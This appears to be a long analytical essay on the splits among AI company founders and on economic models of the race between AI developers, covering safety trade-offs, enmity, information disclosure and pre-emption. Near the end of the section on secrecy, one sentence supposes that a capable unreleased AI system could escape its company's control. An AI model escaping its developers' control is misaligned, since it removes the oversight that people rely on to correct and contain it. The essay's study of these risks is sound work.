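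On 18 May 2026 the jury found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The limit was three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding at once. She suggested that an appeal would be difficult because when Musk knew of the alleged wrongdoing was a question of fact, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Musk promised to appeal anyway, calling the verdict a "calendar technicality". He is right that nobody ruled on whether Altman and Brockman betrayed the charity, but this was because he sued too late.

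### The departures that produced Anthropic

Anthropic's founders usually say they left because of concerns about safety and trust. Amodei told Kantrowitz, in *The Making of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, that a company's leaders must be honest and have sincere motives, and that anyone who works for leaders who lack these qualities is "just contributing to something bad". Business Today (2026) reported that in June 2026 he asked why anyone should argue with people whose vision they neither share nor trust.

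A Wall Street Journal account, republished by To Vima, gives more reasons, and less dignified ones. It relies on interviews with current and former employees, most of whom presumably took sides. In 2017 Brockman suggested that OpenAI might sell AGI to governments, and when Amodei asked which ones, he named the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council. Amodei thought that selling it to Russia and China came close to treason and considered quitting. After Musk left, Amodei agreed to stay on the condition that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge. Altman promised this, but he had also told Brockman and Sutskever that they could fire him if he did a bad job, as Amodei soon learned.

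Amodei, who was research director by then, also kept Brockman off the project that led to GPT-3, the language model on which OpenAI later built its business. Amodei resented how little credit he got, and he was angry to learn that Altman and Brockman were going to see Barack Obama without telling him. In 2019 he got a promotion and a promise of as much publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. An ambitious executive could have had these grievances in any industry.

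One quarrel was directly about safety. During negotiations with Microsoft in 2019, Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands. The top demand was that OpenAI keep its charter's promise to help a careful rival that came close to AGI first, and Altman agreed to it. As the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he later said. According to a New Yorker investigation quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI #16*, Altman denied that the provision existed. Amodei read it aloud and eventually made another colleague confirm to Altman that it was there. Altman says he doesn't remember this.

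By late 2020 a group of colleagues had formed around Amodei. Altman went to his house to ask him to stay. Amodei said that to stay, he would have to report directly to the board, and that he couldn't work with Brockman. Weeks later he left with his sister Daniela and nearly a dozen others.

Scientific disagreement does not easily explain this split. OpenAI had given Amodei between 50% and 60% of its computing power for GPT-3, and at Anthropic he went on building the same kind of model. At OpenAI he lacked a say over when to release models, whom to hire and what to tell the public. Kantrowitz found that some colleagues saw his concern with safety as a way to take over the company. The concern may have been both sincere and a way to gain control. If Amodei believed that Altman would handle AGI badly, he had good reason to want someone else to make the decisions, and from the outside this would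 look like a bid for power.

### The agreement that nobody could write

Suppose two founders both want AGI to go well. Each thinks a good outcome is 80% likely if they control a joint project, 50% likely if the other founder controls it, and 60% likely if the two compete (the numbers are invented). Each would therefore like to merge and be in charge, but would rather compete than work under the other. They could toss a coin for control. Before the toss, each would put the chance of a good outcome at 65%, which is better than competing. But the loser would then put it at 50%, and could raise it to 60% by leaving to compete.

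A binding promise about how the winner would use the technology could solve this, if it raised the loser's estimate from 50% to above 60%. But the founders can't write most of that promise, because they would have to specify which tests show that a system is safe, when to halt, and who should benefit, years before anyone builds the technology. They could agree that AGI must "benefit humanity", but a court would struggle to decide whether it had. And if the holder of AGI became as powerful as the founders feared, a court order might come too late.

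Economists call a contract that doesn't cover every situation incomplete. Oliver Hart, who shared the 2016 Nobel prize in economics for his work on contracts, showed that ownership matters so much in these contracts because the owner decides whatever they leave open. An agreement about AGI leaves nearly everything important open, so people who agree on all the principles can still fight over board seats.

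Donors are in an even weaker position. Sam Brunson, a professor of nonprofit law, told Roytburg that someone who gives money to a charity generally cannot sue if the charity changes course, unless it lied to get the gift. Musk had given about $38 million and received no shares. Microsoft, by contrast, had a contract that gave it the power to block mergers. The charter's promise to help a rival may have been sincere, but it was only a statement of intent, and the contract with Microsoft could now prevent the company from keeping it.

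The difficulty of writing contracts doesn't fully excuse Musk's wish for control. A clause ending his majority after, say, three years would have been simple to write and enforce, because it concerned votes and dates rather than the nature of AGI. If Altman's testimony is accurate, Musk refused such a clause, which suggests that he wanted more than protection against partners he couldn't bind by contract.

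OpenAI and Anthropic briefly discussed reuniting. After the board fired Altman in 2023, its remaining members met Anthropic about a merger in which Anthropic would take over the leadership. According to Drew's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*, Sutskever testified that he was "not excited" by the idea but that Anthropic was at first. If so, Amodei was willing to consider a single project when he would run it. But the proposal would also have removed Altman, whom he distrusted, so we can't tell from it whether control or distrust had kept the companies apart.

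### Leaving for a different method

Researchers also disagree about what will work. Amodei firmly believes in the scaling laws, the observation that AI models improve predictably as developers make them larger and train them with more data and computing power. He first saw the pattern in speech recognition at Baidu, the Chinese search company. Hassabis and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought in 2025 that human-level AI would need further breakthroughs.

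LeCun has since left Meta and founded AMI Labs. He thinks language models will never reach human-level intelligence by predicting text, and his company works on world models, which learn from video and other sensor data to predict how the physical world behaves. David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence relies on reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error. Silver led the work at DeepMind on AlphaZero, which became the best Go player in the world by playing against itself, without studying human games. He hopes systems that learn from their own experience will get much further than systems that learn from human writing.

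These two companies fit the prediction well, since their research differs from most of what the frontier developers do. A large employer might not accommodate them, because training a leading model takes so much computing power that one project can leave too little for the others. GPT-3 must have done this at OpenAI, where it took more than half. A manager who believes in the main project has no reason to divert much of its computing power to a method that will probably fail. For a researcher who thinks the method will succeed, a new company is the only way to test it properly. Google's researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, but by Kantrowitz's account Google did little with it while OpenAI started building on it.

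A distinctive method also helps a founder raise money, because investors have little reason to fund a small copy of OpenAI. But LeCun had argued publicly against language models for years while working at a company that was spending billions on them, so he is unlikely to have taken that position just to attract investors.

Scientific conviction explains less about why the older rivals formed. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all build large language models, and a researcher could move between them without changing methods. Their founders separated over who should be in charge of essentially the same research.

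### How investors make leaving possible

In 2017 a founder who quarrelled with Musk risked losing most of OpenAI's funding. Brockman's notes record Musk complaining that he had supplied 70% of the cash, and predicting that donors would "run to the hills" when they heard the project needed $10 billion. He was largely right about donors. By January 2018 Brockman reported that the people he had spoken to had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. The founders could do without Musk if they offered investors a return, but in practice this meant OpenAI could no longer be purely a nonprofit.

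Later founders have found it easier to raise money. Ineffable Intelligence and AMI Labs each raised around $1 billion in their seed rounds, a startup's first outside funding, which is normally a few million dollars. Safe Superintelligence has raised more than $3 billion and reached a valuation of $32 billion, according to CTech, although it has promised not to sell anything until it has built superintelligence. Well-known researchers who lose an argument may now find it easier to start a company than to give in.

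These investors can't be relying on revenue, and they know little about the product. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive and one of Anthropic's first backers, told Kantrowitz that investors at this stage have "essentially no data" and must decide based on the people. He thought Amodei was a brilliant scientist. Amodei had also promised him that he would run a very small company, but Schmidt said it had become a very large and normal one.

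A company's purpose can shift towards commerce without investors demanding it. A company that has raised a billion dollars to train one model needs several billion to train the next, and has to show either revenue or a prospect of it. Customers then need support, and salespeople need something new to sell. In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a memo distinguishing market companies, which do good by selling useful products, from public-good companies, which do safety research and address AGI's dangers. He thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market. Fortune finds it ironic that he and his colleagues left OpenAI partly because it emphasised commercial products too much, then built a great commercial success themselves. Amodei says safety and commerce have "synergies", because businesses value trust and reliability. That is plausible when safety means a model that follows instructions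 and doesn't leak secrets, but less so when it means delaying a model that customers are waiting for.

OpenAI has moved further from where it began. In 2015 its founders announced an organisation with no obligation to generate financial returns. Tom's Hardware reported that in 2026 it had about $1.15 trillion in long-term infrastructure commitments. Its nonprofit foundation still controls the business but owns only about a quarter of it. OpenAI reasonably argues that a pure nonprofit would have fallen behind, and Musk said much the same in 2018. Both treat staying at the frontier as a fixed aim that OpenAI's structure had to adapt to.

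### Shares as a reason to stay and to leave

Anthropic went public in November 2026. That July, Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) had described the coming sale as a potential trillion-dollar offering. At a $1 trillion valuation, an employee who owned 0.01% of the company would have shares worth $100 million.

Technology companies pay much of their staff in shares, usually released over several years so that people who leave early lose some of them. This makes employees care about the company's value and makes it costly for them to resign in protest. When Brockman's stake in OpenAI stood at $30 billion, delaying a risky model would have cost him $3 billion if it had lowered the company's valuation by 10%. Few people have ever stood to lose so much money by being cautious, though he may well have voted for the delay anyway.

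A public listing strengthens some of these incentives and weakens others. The share price shows everyone at the company, daily, what investors think of its decisions, including a decision to slow down. But once employees can sell their shares, they depend less on their employer and can afford to resign on principle, give the money away, or start their own companies. Anyone at a frontier developer who is thinking of starting a company can see how much the group who left OpenAI at the end of 2020 built in less than six years.

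More people have left to start their own organisations when investors were generous. That would happen if founders were motivated by money, but it would also happen if they had any other motive, since a researcher who leaves over a scientific conviction or an intolerable boss also needs somebody to pay for the chips. A rise in departures during a funding boom therefore doesn't show why founders want to leave.

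### Choices that cost money

Founders have good reason to sound high-minded, so a company's willingness to give up money is better evidence of its motives than what its founders say. The loss is evidence only if the company expected it at the time and did not hope to earn the money back.

In early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over how the military could use AI, and the Trump administration barred Anthropic from doing business with the Pentagon. Sam Altman then announced that OpenAI would do classified work for the department. Anthropic had given up a very large customer to a rival and made an enemy of the government that regulates it. By July, Axios was describing Anthropic as the most isolated of the AI leaders.

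Anthropic's refusal is decent evidence that its leaders care about something besides revenue. The public fight with the Pentagon was excellent publicity for Anthropic, whose staff, according to To Vima, describe its brand strategy as presenting it as the "healthy alternative" to its rivals. The dispute can't have hurt it much either, since Axios called it the world's most valuable startup that summer. But Anthropic did not know this when it refused, and the government could have done far more damage. A company interested only in profit would probably have taken the contract and still advertised itself as principled. The episode doesn't show that Anthropic's leaders care about safety more than about winning, because they never had to choose between the two.

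OpenAI also lost its largest backer by rejecting Musk in 2017, and the motives for that decision are even harder to separate. Sutskever and Brockman said they were preventing a dictatorship. Brockman was also wondering how to get to $1 billion, and Musk's terms threatened that too. He would have rejected Musk for either reason, so we can't tell from the decision which one moved him. His journal, which is valuable because he wrote it for himself, contains both motives.

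Altman's only stake in OpenAI is an indirect one through Y Combinator, which is unusual restraint for the head of an $852 billion company. But Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reported that he owns shares in companies that do business with OpenAI, including the fusion company Helion. The people who distrust him mostly accuse him of wanting power rather than money. Musk, too, turned down shares in OpenAI's for-profit arm several times, by OpenAI's account. He had said during the 2017 talks that he didn't care about equity personally and just needed $80 billion for a city on Mars.

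These founders seem to have found it easier to give up money than control. Musk donated $38 million and left when he couldn't be in charge. Amodei left the best-funded language project in the world when he couldn't report to the board. Sutskever could have retired on his OpenAI shares, which were worth about $7 billion by the time of the trial, but he started another company.

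## How competition changes the choice between speed and safety

Even a careful newcomer can raise the overall risk if its arrival makes the other developers hurry. Nobody can observe this effect directly, because we can't rerun the industry with fewer companies, so researchers have built mathematical models of the race. These models can show why careful people would take risks they dislike and what would lead them to take fewer, but not how dangerous AI is, because the researchers have to supply that number themselves.

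### Cutting corners to finish first

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; published in a journal in 2016) describes a simple model that most of the later ones respond to. In the model, several teams want to build the first AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and *μ*, then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

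A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Musk presumably had a fairly high *e* in 2016, when he thought a DeepMind win would be very bad news.

Suppose there are *n* teams and none of them knows how capable anybody is, itself included. They all choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning goes up by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *se* more than losing, so the team gains *εse*/*μ*. But it might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added *ε* to the chance of a disaster, which costs it *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

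*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. With two teams, full enmity (*e* = 1) and *μ* = 1, the risk is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. Halving the enmity between two teams (*e* = 0.5) reduces the risk to zero. A larger *μ* also lowers the risk, because natural differences in capability then decide most races and a team gains little by skimping on safety.

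The surprising result concerns information. For full enmity and *μ* = 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak cuts corners on safety because it has little chance of winning otherwise. When every team's capability is public, the risk depends on how close the race is. The strongest team always wins, but the size of its lead limits how many precautions it can take, and it gives up nearly all of them if the second team is right behind.

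Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, object to two of the assumptions. The first is that the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead, although luck plays a large part in real research. The second is that only the winner can cause a disaster, although a company that came a close second with a badly made AI could presumably cause one too. When they let the losers' precautions affect safety as well, the race became more dangerous, because teams relied on one another to be careful and overall safety depended more on the weaker teams, which took the fewest precautions.

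Another weakness is that each team chooses once and can't respond to what the others do. A team that would happily be careful if its rival were has no way to see the rival's choice first.

### Racing at an expected loss

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the only drawback of safety is that a team loses points in the race. Real companies have a limited number of researchers and chips, and those working on safety can't also work on capability. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) include this constraint in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes AGI less likely to end in "doom" but delays it. If more firms share the same total resources, the industry puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

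They also find that once the number of firms passes a critical level, the expected value of AGI turns from positive to negative even for the firm that builds it, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda explains why in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

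Some invented numbers show how this can be rational. Suppose a disaster is worth −100 to a firm, winning a race that ends well is worth 20, and the chance of disaster is 25% whoever wins. Building AGI is then worth 0.75 × 20 − 0.25 × 100, or −10. Letting a rival build it is worth −25, because the firm bears the same risk with no chance of winning. The firm would much prefer that nobody built AGI, which is worth 0, but if somebody is going to build it, the firm would rather do so itself.

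This is the founders' argument without the premise that the firm would be safer than its rivals. The firm only has to assume that somebody will build AGI anyway, which is true because every other firm is reasoning the same way. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar "suicide region", in which firms race despite an expected loss.

More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. When there are few firms, more resources can make AGI safer, since a firm with more chips can use more of them for safety, but in a crowded market they make it more dangerous. A government that restricted chips could therefore do harm if only two or three firms were competing. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

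Bueno de Mesquita also suggests why executives ask for regulation while spending billions on development. Rules that bind the whole industry relieve each firm of the pressure to keep up with the others, so even a purely selfish firm might want them. That seems right, so a company's call for regulation is weak evidence of how public-spirited it is.

The model's assumption that the pool of resources is fixed is doubtful. Neolabs have raised billions of dollars that investors might not otherwise have given to OpenAI or Google, so a new company brings money into the race as well as dividing what is already there. The assumption fits experienced researchers and the best chips better, because both are scarce. The model also assumes that firms decide once and cannot change course later, as do the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

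Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) apply similar reasoning to two countries in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Each country chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to managing risk. Restraint becomes more stable once the countries think the downsides of accelerated AGI outweigh the advantage of being first. Even then, they may accelerate, just as both companies could end up racing in the earlier coordination game.

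### When two firms would rather pace

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them. In their model, firms can watch each other and change course at any moment.

Two firms each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and each firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research and of society's preparations, rises at a constant speed *g* that neither firm controls. As long as the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold, there is no risk of disaster. Once it passes the threshold, both firms face a hazard rate *λ*, which is the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. The hazard is shared because a disaster ends both firms' profits forever, whichever one crossed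 the threshold.

Before any disaster, a firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's. The simplest version has the same hazard everywhere above the threshold. With time in years, and with illustrative values, its symbols are these:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| *g* | Speed at which the safety threshold rises, where racing is 1 | 0.5 |
| *α* | Yearly growth in a firm's profit from its own racing | 0.3 |
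| *β* | Yearly loss of profit from its rival's racing | 0.2 |
| *r* | Discount rate, by which future profits count for less | 0.15 |
| *λ* | Hazard rate above the threshold | varies |

Suppose both firms start level, exactly at the threshold. If both pace, they advance at speed *g* and run no risk. Their profits grow at *g*(*α* − *β*) a year, and the stream of future profits is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)) times what they now earn in a year. If both race, profits grow faster, at *α* − *β*, but the firms may lose everything at rate *λ*, so the stream is worth 1/(*r* + *λ* − (*α* − *β*)). Comparing the two, pacing together pays at least as well as racing together when

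*λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*)

The right-hand side is the growth the firms give up by slowing down. With *g* = 0.5 and *α* − *β* = 0.1, it is 0.05, so slowing down and not slowing down are worth the same when the hazard is exactly 5% a year.

Below this cutoff, pacing can't last, because either firm can guarantee itself at least the value of joint racing by racing, and neither would settle for less. Above it, both firms would be better off pacing, but they may still race. Suppose one firm is slightly ahead and its rival will race no matter what. If the leader races too, its profit grows at *α* − *β* and it faces the hazard *λ*. If it drops to the safe speed for a while, it faces no hazard until the rival catches up, but its profit grows at only *gα* − *β*. Slowing down alone is worth it only if *λ* is greater than (1 − *g*)*α*, which is 0.15 here.

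The two cutoffs differ by (1 − *g*)*β*. When both firms slow down, each is partly compensated for its lost growth, because its rival does it less harm. A firm that slows down alone gets no such compensation. The result is three regions:

| Hazard per year | Joint pacing is worth | Joint racing is worth | Which is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10.0 | 14.3 | Only racing |
| 8% | 10.0 | 7.7 | Both |
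| 20% | 10.0 | 4.0 | Only pacing |

The middle region is another coordination game, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. The gain from racing can be very small. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down for a while against a rival that keeps racing ends up only about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced, but a profit-maximising firm still races.

The threat of a race can also keep firms from starting one. Two firms could pace themselves on the understanding that if either speeds up, both will race from then on. In the middle region this threat is credible because racing is the best reply to a rival that races.

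Moderate danger is the worst kind in these results. Firms facing a hazard of 20% a year stay safe, while firms facing 4% race, and over ten years of racing at 4% the chance of disaster is 33%. They accept this risk because in the model they stand to lose only their own future profit, and other people's deaths don't count. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms would pace more readily if they counted the losses to society, so the model may overstate how much companies race when their leaders care about more than money. But firms respond to the hazard they believe they face, so an executive like Zuckerberg, who expects normal guardrails to be enough, will act as if the hazard were in the lowest region.

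Faster safety research makes AI safer and also makes pacing easier. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, firms that stay at the threshold give up less growth, and the cutoffs fall from 5% and 15% to 2% and 6%. But if the hazard grows steadily with the distance above the threshold, instead of staying constant, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as a racing firm.

The choice also depends on how far ahead of safety the firms already are. Firms above the threshold have to stop and wait for safety to catch up, losing growth while their existing models still pose a risk. With the values above and a hazard of 8%, two evenly matched firms would rather wait than race only if safety could catch up within about 2.3 years. If it would take longer, they would keep racing, even though they would have paced if they had started before crossing the threshold. This is discouraging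 for anyone who thinks today's models are already well ahead of what safety researchers can handle.

The model's main weakness is that both firms know exactly where the threshold is and how dangerous it is to cross, while real companies disagree about both. Neither firm in the model can make safety advance faster by spending more on it. The model also has only two firms, so it leaves out the possibility of a third that refuses to cooperate.

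### How much of the race is for the prize

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, profits rise smoothly and neither firm can win the market outright. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, adds a commercial prize that only one lab can win. Three labs go through a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power to put into capability research for the whole period. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three have at stake. If no catastrophe occurs, one lab wins the prize. Arriving a month before a rival improves a lab's odds against that rival by about 8%, and arriving a year before multiplies them by 2.5.

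In Gan's model, racing labs put 50% of their computing power into capability research, and the takeoff period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. These figures are inputs to the model rather than findings. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assumed the 50% share, and then adjusted the value of a head start until racing labs would choose that share.

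If a common rule set one research share for all the same labs, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 5.8%. If every lab also had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, the chance would be 4.1%. The rule is designed to serve the labs' interests, not the public's, so on these assumptions competition makes the labs themselves worse off.

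Under the common rule, labs would put only 0.06% of their computing power into capability research. That research would still grow, because computing power doubles every six months in the model. After 69 months each lab has about 2,900 times as much as it started with, and 0.06% of that is more than its entire original stock. Meanwhile, each year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level of capability by almost two-thirds. The common rule works only because the model assumes this. If safety research achieved nothing, delay would only add months of exposure, and Gan's labs would not slow down even if they acted together.

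Gan compares the three labs with the industry as a whole by asking how much an extra month of delay must reduce the total hazard before somebody accepts it. Under a common rule, it has to reduce it by the monthly discount rate *r*, which is 0.25%. A racing lab demands

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

where *N* is the number of labs, *κ* (0.075) measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and *π* (one half) is the prize's share of everything at stake. This comes to about 8.3%, or 33 times as much. Discounting accounts for 0.25 of those percentage points. Another 0.5 come from the shared hazard, because each lab bears only a third of the danger that its own speed creates. The remaining 7.5 come from the contest for the prize.

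It would be easy to conclude that the prize explains nearly everything, but the two forces also strengthen each other. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger it creates will take three times as much risk for the same improvement in its odds. Gan therefore removes each force separately:

| | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both forces (racing) | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
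| Only the contest for the prize | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Only the shared hazard | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

Removing the contest first cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement possible from both removing the contest and making every lab count all the danger it creates. If labs already counted all that danger, removing the contest would cut the risk only from 33% to 5.8%, or 39% of the improvement. The average of the two shares is 65%. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the average falls to 44%, and the shared hazard becomes the more important force. The contest therefore matters a great deal, but how much depends on how dangerous AI is to begin with.

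One lab can't reduce the risk much by itself. If it slows to the pace of the common rule, its two rivals reduce their research share from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. That reduction is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three labs. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues are more hopeful, because in their model a firm that convincingly commits to caution leads its rivals to slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals' reactions depend on the size of the prize, and they respond to a slight slowdown by speeding up when the prize is small compared with the rest of what they have at stake.

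Requiring more safety work also reduces risk less than one would hope, because labs use some of the extra safety to go faster. When every lab in Gan's model must spend 25% of its computing power on safety but can still race, the labs raise their research share from 50% to 75%, and the risk falls only to 54%. Gan therefore expects that the White House Accord of September 2026 won't slow the race, because it provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed.

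The precise numbers don't deserve much trust. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, impatience and the shared hazard alone would push labs in the model to put more than half their computing power into research, so no prize is needed to explain why they put in half. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher gives a figure of 5–10%, though for AI in general and not for an 18-month takeoff. Labs in the model also can't change their research share over time, which rules out the kind of mutual restraint that Fudenberg and Koh study. The direction of the result seems fairly robust, since labs race faster than they would jointly choose to in every case that Gan reports.

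### Whether more rivals make it worse

In Gan's model, a single lab would behave as the common rule requires, because it would have nobody to beat and would bear all the danger itself. Two labs put 11% of their computing power into research and run a 53% risk of catastrophe. The risk is 75% with three labs. It reaches 81% with four and stays there with five, because the labs are already doing as much research as they can. The first rival therefore adds far more risk than the fourth. These figures assume that splitting the industry among more labs doesn't in itself make it more dangerous. If each new lab brings its own hazard, labs may race less hard as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated, which go up to five labs.

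In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025), who later co-developed the model with the critical number of firms, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Each player chooses how much to restrict its technology. Fewer restrictions make the technology more powerful, but if any player goes past some unknown limit, everyone is destroyed. In equilibrium, all players choose the same level of restrictions, and the most reckless player determines how strict that level can be. The others gain nothing by being more careful, since the reckless player has already exposed them to the danger.

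By Polborn's formula, two is the worst number of players as long as they value winning less than they fear the catastrophe. A player that loosens its restrictions a little improves its chance of winning in proportion to (*N* − 1)/*N*², which is 0.25 with two players and 0.16 with five. With more players, a small advantage is less likely to decide who wins, but a catastrophe harms each player just as much.

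The models' results differ partly because they hold different things constant. Polborn's players have no budget to divide, so adding a player doesn't take resources away from safety. It also doesn't change how much risk the most reckless player will accept. In practice, each new company could be more reckless than all the others, and by Polborn's reasoning it would then set the pace for everybody. Armstrong and colleagues found an exception in their own model. If teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, extra teams reduce the risk, because the winner is more likely to be a strong team that didn't need to cut corners. With *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

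Competition can even slow firms down. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that firms sometimes rush a product out to be first, but sometimes wait to learn from a rival's experience. Waiting is more plausible for a risky new product than for AGI, where the firm that waits might not get a chance to catch up.

On balance, more rivals probably make the race more dangerous, though each new one adds less danger than the last. Gan and Polborn agree that the biggest change is from one developer to two. If so, a founder who challenges a lone frontrunner, as OpenAI's founders did, bears much more responsibility for the danger than one who starts the thirtieth neolab.

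### What rivals should know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues found that teams take more risks when they know how capable their rivals are, while Fudenberg and Koh find that firms have more trouble holding back when they can't see their rivals' capabilities. These findings are compatible because firms use the information at different points in the two models. In Armstrong and colleagues' older model, teams learn where everyone stands and then make a single, final choice, so they can use the information only to decide how much risk to take. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep watching one another and can use the information to check whether a rival is still holding back.

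Even when teams choose only once, knowing each other's capabilities doesn't always increase the risk. Emery and colleagues point out that teams cut corners when they discover they are close together, but feel less pressure to do so when they discover they are far apart, because the race is nearly decided. Which effect is larger depends on how decisive a small lead is. In their main simulation, making everyone's capability public was worse than keeping it private only in very decisive races, where a team ahead by half the value of full precautions would win at odds of about 20 to 1 or better. When luck mattered more, public knowledge was safer. It can also be safer in the original model if the teams don't much mind losing. With two teams and both *e* and *μ* at 0.5, the risk is 78% when capabilities are private and 67% when they are public.

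Both models are safest when developers know nothing about how capable any AI system is, including their own. Companies can't choose that condition, because a developer that trains a system soon finds out how good it is.

Fudenberg and Koh model secrecy by supposing that a firm's new capabilities become visible only when it releases them, after a delay *L*. A firm that has promised to pace could then race in secret for that long, gaining a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival noticed. It would keep that lead even if the rival raced from then on. If the hazard is below the lower cutoff, firms race whether or not they can see each other, and if it is above the upper one, they can pace despite any delay. In between, they can pace only if the delay is short enough. With the same illustrative values as before, firms can tolerate a delay of about six months at a hazard of 5.5% a year, one year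 at 6%, and three years at 8%. Companies that are only just willing to pace therefore need to see each other's progress almost as it happens. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting outside evaluators into the companies to track models before release.

Disclosing their progress could make AI companies either more or less cautious. Companies that would hold back if they were sure the others were doing the same would get the assurance they need. But companies that are racing regardless might learn that they are nearly tied or that they are behind, which could push them to take more risks. In the experiment with human players in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), those who fell behind made more unsafe choices. It would make sense for companies to agree on a pace first and make disclosure part of that agreement.

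Gan considers a more radical kind of openness, in which every lab publishes its research findings at once, so no lab can get ahead. Each lab's research would also advance all the labs equally, so each lab would take into account all the danger its research added. In the model, this slows the labs to the pace of the common rule without enforcement. But real companies would publish late and keep their best ideas to themselves, and foreign rivals would read whatever they did publish. A lab that kept one important discovery secret would have an advantage over the others while still using everything they published.

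Fudenberg and Koh may still underestimate the danger of secrecy. In their model, an unreleased capability earns no profit and can't cause a disaster. But a company can use an unreleased AI system in its own research, and a sufficiently capable system could escape the company's control before release.

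## How believing oneself the safest developer speeds up the race

Founders of AI companies rarely see all developers as equally trustworthy, though most models of the race treat them that way. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to think and behave, calls the company's work on a technology it considers dangerous a "calculated bet". Anthropic thinks that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others. Anyone who believes their own company is safer than its rivals has a reason to hurry that is unrelated to profit, and that reason gets stronger the more they fear a disaster.

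In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the finance scholar David Tan shows how strong this effect can get. His model starts with two developers who think equally well of each other.

### Why the cost of a disaster cancels out

Either developer can deploy AGI at any moment, and the game ends when one of them does. The one that deploys is the leader and the other is the follower. A working AGI is worth *V*, which tends to rise as the technology improves, and deploying it costs *I*. With probability *π* the AGI is safe, and the follower gets a share *S* of its value while the leader keeps the rest. With probability 1 − *π* it causes a disaster that costs each of them *D*. Their expected payoffs are:

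Leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

Follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

The term (1 − *π*)*D* appears in both lines because the disaster hits the follower just as hard as the leader. A developer choosing between the two roles subtracts one payoff from the other, and the term disappears. What remains is (1 − 2*S*)*πV* − *I*. Going first therefore beats going second as soon as *V* passes

pre-emption threshold = *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*π*)

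which does not contain *D*. A disaster ten times as bad would not delay deployment by a day.

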